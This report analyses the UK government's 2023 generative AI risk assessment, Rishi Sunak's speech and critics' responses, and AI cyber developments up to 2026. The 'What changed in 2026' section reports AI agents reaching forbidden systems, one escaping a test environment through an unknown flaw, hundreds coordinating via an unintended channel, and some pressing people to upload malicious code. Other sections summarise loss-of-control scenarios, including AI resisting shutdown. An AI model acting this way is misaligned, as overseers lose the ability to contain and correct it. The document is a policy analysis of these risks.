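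The hacking forecast also scores better because the event did not happen. Suppose analysts give ten events a 30 per cent chance each, and three of them happen. Their estimates exactly match how often the events happened, but their average score is 0.21, because the three that happened score 0.49 each and the other seven score 0.09. A single event that did not happen cannot show whether 30 per cent was a good estimate. "Unlikely" allowed up to about a one-in-three chance of fully automated hacking by 2025, so the government would not have been badly wrong if it had happened.

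### What changed in 2026

AI's hacking skills grew faster than the 2025 figures had suggested. AISI tests published in May 2026 showed that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Doubling every five months means growth of about 5.3 times a year, compared with about 2.8 times for doubling every eight months. Some of this speed-up happened in 2025, but the figures came out later.

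In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier AI to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They were urging leaders to act, and the line has no yardstick term or defined event, so it would be as hard to score as the vaguer parts of the 2023 paper. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* noted that US intelligence agencies had already received early access to Anthropic's newest models.

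Over the summer, AI agents went beyond their instructions in several tests. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases. Agents had reached real-world systems they were not supposed to enter, and one had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Some agents tried to get people to do things for them, such as upload malicious code.

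Narayan stressed that all of this happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing best practice would "almost certainly" have prevented it. This is hard to reconcile with Narayan's acknowledgement in the same statement that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. The government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

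In these incidents, agents had broken into real systems with nobody directing each step, which is close to what the government's earlier hacking forecast had called unlikely by 2025. It is less clear whether the incidents also refute the NCSC's 2025 judgement about "advanced" attacks, because in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The incidents also challenge the main judgement about amplification, because an AI system that attacks computers without anyone wanting it to is hard to describe as an old risk made worse. In 2023 the government had mentioned risks from the unpredictability of AI systems, but only in half a sentence.

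Criminals and hostile states were slower to change. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judged that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity but unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. The NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, the period the review covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that most successful attacks still used familiar methods, including stolen passwords and known flaws.

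The forecasts for the next two years are bolder. The NCSC's latest full assessment of the subject, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028. In June its chief executive gave the NCSC's view that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 (*RUSI's Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). By November the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by the same year, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). That forecast gives an event, a date and a probability range of 80 to 90 per cent, so it is much easier to check than most of the 2023 paper, although investigators would still have to establish that AI powered the malware.

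AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC still expected AI to improve existing techniques more than it found new vulnerabilities. It also described urgent repairs the week before to two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70 per cent of websites, which AI had helped to discover. A new flaw is not a new kind of threat, but AI was bad at finding such flaws in 2023.

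Attacks did increase in the autumn. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were exploiting known weaknesses by combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, so the open models that had trailed the leading models in 2025 were now good enough to be useful.

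A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest cyber range AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to reassess their risk and expose fewer systems to the internet.

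## How did Rishi Sunak use the assessment, and what did critics say?

Rishi Sunak used the generative AI assessment, along with the two other papers, to argue for a government institute that would test AI models before Parliament passed any new laws. Three of the four dangers he described also appear in the assessment, with some important qualifications. The fourth, that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI, comes from the other two papers. Most critics were responding to the speech or the summit's agenda, and their complaints apply less to the assessment.

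### Four warnings

In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, Sunak called it a "highly unusual step" to publish an analysis of AI risks "including an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", according to the UK Government's transcript. He said the reports "provide a stark warning".

The first warning was that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. The UK Government's generative AI assessment supports this, with a caveat about materials and skill. The UK Government's discussion paper was more cautious still. Experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the biological threat, and studies had not yet tested whether it helped attackers more than a web search. AISI's later research made that comparison and found that models helped.

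Sunak next warned that AI could help terrorists spread "fear and destruction" more widely. The assessment partly supports the claim about fear, since it says AI could improve propaganda and recruitment. It is much less alarming about destruction, because the government judged that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to using AI for sophisticated attacks. Sunak left out this judgement, one of the firmest in the paper.

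Sunak's warning about crime was, if anything, too mild. He said criminals "could exploit" AI for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, but the government had judged it highly likely that AI would make several of these crimes more frequent and sophisticated. He also used "could" for weapons and terrorism, so listeners could not tell that the government was much surer about crime.

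Finally, Sunak said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through "super intelligence". He also quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The generative AI assessment contains no such warning. Its closest statement is that experts disagree about whether generative AI is a step towards artificial general intelligence.

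The discussion paper, by contrast, has a section on loss of control. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or more effective, until it became too difficult to take back control. Or AI systems might actively seek influence, which would require both a tendency to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The government thought the systems of 2023 lacked that ability, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

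GO-Science described three routes to catastrophe in the UK Government's future risks paper. An AI system might pursue its goal in ways that harm people and resist attempts to switch it off. One company's model might run so many important systems that its failure would damage them all. Or people might come to depend irreversibly on systems they do not understand.

Sunak did not say which warning came from which paper. Listeners who had just heard about an intelligence assessment may well have assumed that Britain's intelligence agencies were worried about superintelligence, but the published papers do not show that they were.

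Sunak qualified this warning heavily. He said it was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right ..." and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest AI developers were worried too. The developers' worry is weaker evidence than it seems. GO-Science had cautioned that AI companies attract investment partly by making their models seem powerful, and that such incentives were highly likely to influence what people in the industry said.

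### Tests first, laws later

Sunak's main conclusion was that the government needed its own ability to test AI. At the time, only the companies developing AI were testing the safety of their models. They did not always understand what the models might become capable of, and competition encouraged them to move quickly. Sunak said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

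The government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The government launched it at the summit a week later and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

Sunak said new laws would have to wait. He called this "a point of principle", because the government would always presume in favour of innovation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

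Sunak also wanted an international panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. This led to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Yoshua Bengio and 100 experts produced with advisers from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. A second edition found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The 2023 assessment had also covered these three risks.

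### Speculative dangers and present harms

Many critics thought the government was dwelling on catastrophes that might never happen while neglecting harms that AI was already causing. Some had made this criticism of the summit before the speech. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported on a panel discussion on 25 October at which Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, objected to the focus on "a small basket of speculative risks". Brooks thought that talk of "frontier risks" made old problems, such as unreliable and unaccountable systems, look new, and feared that a few firms would dominate AI, as they already did web search and social media. Gina Neff, who ran a centre for technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, complained that monopoly power was not on the summit's agenda.

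Brooks and Neff were right about the summit's priorities. The government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. In a press release, the government promised that delegates would discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, but presented these as additional topics. After the speech, Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union complained that the summit excluded workers and unions, even though AI threatened jobs and could worsen prejudice in recruitment.

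Gizmodo, a technology news site, made a similar complaint about the discussion paper. It cited Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who argued that talk of doom was irresponsible because it diverted attention from more pressing harms that people could do something about. The complaint fits the discussion paper poorly, because the paper covers false information, job losses and biased decisions before misuse and loss of control. Gizmodo's own list of dangers included fake kidnapping calls made with cloned voices, which had already happened. Gizmodo also took "frontier AI" to mean future systems, but the government's definition included the models behind ChatGPT.

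Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute read the papers differently. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), a collection of reactions to the speech, Mittelstadt was "relieved" to find them more concerned with known, near-term risks to society than early signs had suggested, but called their lack of attention to AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". GO-Science had mentioned energy use, but only in passing.

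The complaint about speculation applies least to the generative AI assessment. The government limited the paper to the period up to 2025, ranked digital harms such as fraud highest, and warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people adopting useful technology. Critics could still fairly object that the paper does not discuss job losses and has only a few words on discrimination. The complaint applies more to Sunak's speech, because he spent longer on superintelligence than on the other three dangers combined.

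GO-Science, which had consulted Brooks among other experts, partly agreed with the critics. It wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", because learning to reduce today's harms is good preparation for later ones.

### Can anyone see that far ahead?

Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering at Oxford whom GO-Science had also consulted, responded to the speech by arguing that extrapolation is "often no better than random", so thinking about AI's long-term risks without data would achieve little. He wanted researchers to study systems already in use, such as San Francisco's robotaxis, independently of the companies that ran them. If the companies refused to share their data, he thought regulation might be necessary. He added that lessons from these short-term risks might later help with longer-term ones.

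This objection applies to Sunak's warning about superintelligence and to parts of the discussion paper. There the government relied on scaling laws, which predict how much better a model will get at guessing the next word with more computing power and data. These laws had held over a huge range of model sizes, but the government conceded that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have. GO-Science was also wary of numerical forecasts, which it said often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the generative AI assessment, because it forecasts only about two years ahead.

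Unreliable extrapolation is not a reason to relax, however, because a danger may arrive sooner than expected as well as later. Matthias Holweg of Oxford's business school said in the same collection that AI was "several key development stages away" from going out of control. Less than three years later, AI agents broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. These escapes are very far from humanity losing control, but they have given researchers some of the data Tarassenko thought was missing.

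### Accidents as well as attacks

In a December 2023 study for the Alan Turing Institute, Janjeva and colleagues argued that discussion of technology and national security had historically focused on adversaries who intended harm. Now that so many people had access to generative AI, they thought governments also had to consider unintended harm. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI* made this its main point.

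The study's central example was "improper AI adoption", the misguided acquisition or use of AI systems. For instance, a power company afraid of falling behind its rivals might give a model work that it can't do reliably, and staff who trust the model too much might not check the results. Janjeva and colleagues pointed out that errors do less harm to attackers than to defenders. A criminal whose model writes faulty malware loses little, but a similar mistake in a defensive system could cause a serious security breach.

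Janjeva and colleagues were criticising a general way of thinking, not the government's generative AI assessment, which their criticism only partly fits. The government paid most attention to "threat actors", but it also said that anyone could pose a threat through "malicious use, misuse or mishap". It devoted one of its risk categories to insecure use and misuse, which covers data leaks, biased systems, invented answers and failures that spread from one large organisation to others.

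The criticism fits Sunak's four warnings better. Three were about people using AI to do harm and the fourth was about superintelligence, so none covered ordinary mistakes. He mentioned bias and misinformation only later, as subjects for the new institute to study.

The Turing study also gives reasons to doubt some of Sunak's warnings about malicious use. It found that making a lethal substance takes much more than getting answers from a chatbot, which limits how much AI can help unskilled attackers. Radicalisation, it found, has a human element that the models of 2023 were unlikely to replicate soon. Interviewees mentioned disinformation more than any other risk, but one government official thought a state would not need generative AI for it, because spreading false stories is harder than writing them. Janjeva and colleagues hoped that seeing most of these dangers as existing ones that AI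 makes worse would "dampen unwarranted hysteria".

They recommended that the new institute test how people and organisations use AI systems as well as what the models can do. They also wanted the government to decide in advance on areas, such as critical infrastructure, where AI must never take irreversible actions without human approval.

### Strong warnings, few rules

Other critics thought Sunak had described serious dangers but proposed too little to deal with them. Mittelstadt called the claim that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", given how much research already existed. Mittelstadt cited the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive as evidence that lawmakers could set out a society's values before a technology matured, and argued that if they didn't, companies would in effect decide what governments could regulate.

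Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that no industry can regulate itself and that technology executives have too many conflicts of interest to advise governments on regulation. She also complained that serious researchers, many of them women, had been raising the alarm for years, but that Sunak became interested only when powerful men with ties to big technology companies did.

Sunak answered that the new institute would check the companies' work. But the institute would depend on their cooperation, and the discussion paper gives reasons to worry about that. The government compared AI safety to climate change, where companies do not pay for all the harm they cause. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind them. Economists often see such market failures as a case for regulation, but the discussion paper was not a statement of policy and left open whether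 to regulate.

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised the government's preoccupation with extreme risks and its reliance on voluntary measures. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee supported the government's overall approach but thought it had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". It thought the most immediate security risk was that AI would make existing malicious activities easier and cheaper, which is close to the main judgement of the generative AI assessment.

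The committee nevertheless wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it would be "naïve" to rely on promises from a few firms. It judged a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, unlikely but possible within three years. There were no agreed warning signs of one, and the committee said this "intelligence blind spot" needed immediate attention. The committee was criticising the government's whole strategy, not the generative AI assessment. But early warning is part of the JIO's job, so it would be an obvious body to help fill the gap.

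The House of Lords Library noted that the UK still had no AI-specific legislation at the start of 2026, although Labour had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore strengthening a cyber security bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told AI companies not to release systems they could not adequately control.

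### Who answers for AI threats now

In October 2025, two years after the generative AI assessment left out loss of control, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke publicly about the issue, citing "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight". He was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. He said people should expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the problem.

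When parliamentarians asked about such risks, ministers pointed to civilian bodies. That same month, a peer asked in the House of Lords whether the government had assessed what superintelligent AI could do to national security. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd (2025) did not say whether it had, but replied that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and that AISI's role was to build the evidence.

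In February 2026 the government faced another question, about whether the next National Risk Register, its public guide to the emergencies the country should prepare for, would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis (2026) made no commitment in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office. He said that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that AI was also part of the Chronic Risks Analysis, a government assessment of medium- and long-term challenges. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

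That department also has a Central AI Risk Function, set up in autumn 2023, which works with AISI to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks. Since October 2026, AISI and the NCSC have been working out how the country should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than other emergencies. A Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider work.

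The JIO may well have assessed AI again since 2023, but neither Lloyd nor Jarvis cited a JIC or JIO assessment of AI when answering Parliament, and neither minister was asked for one. The Lords committee did not name either body when it summarised its concern about an intelligence blind spot. The NCSC has published AI threat assessments under its own name since January 2024.
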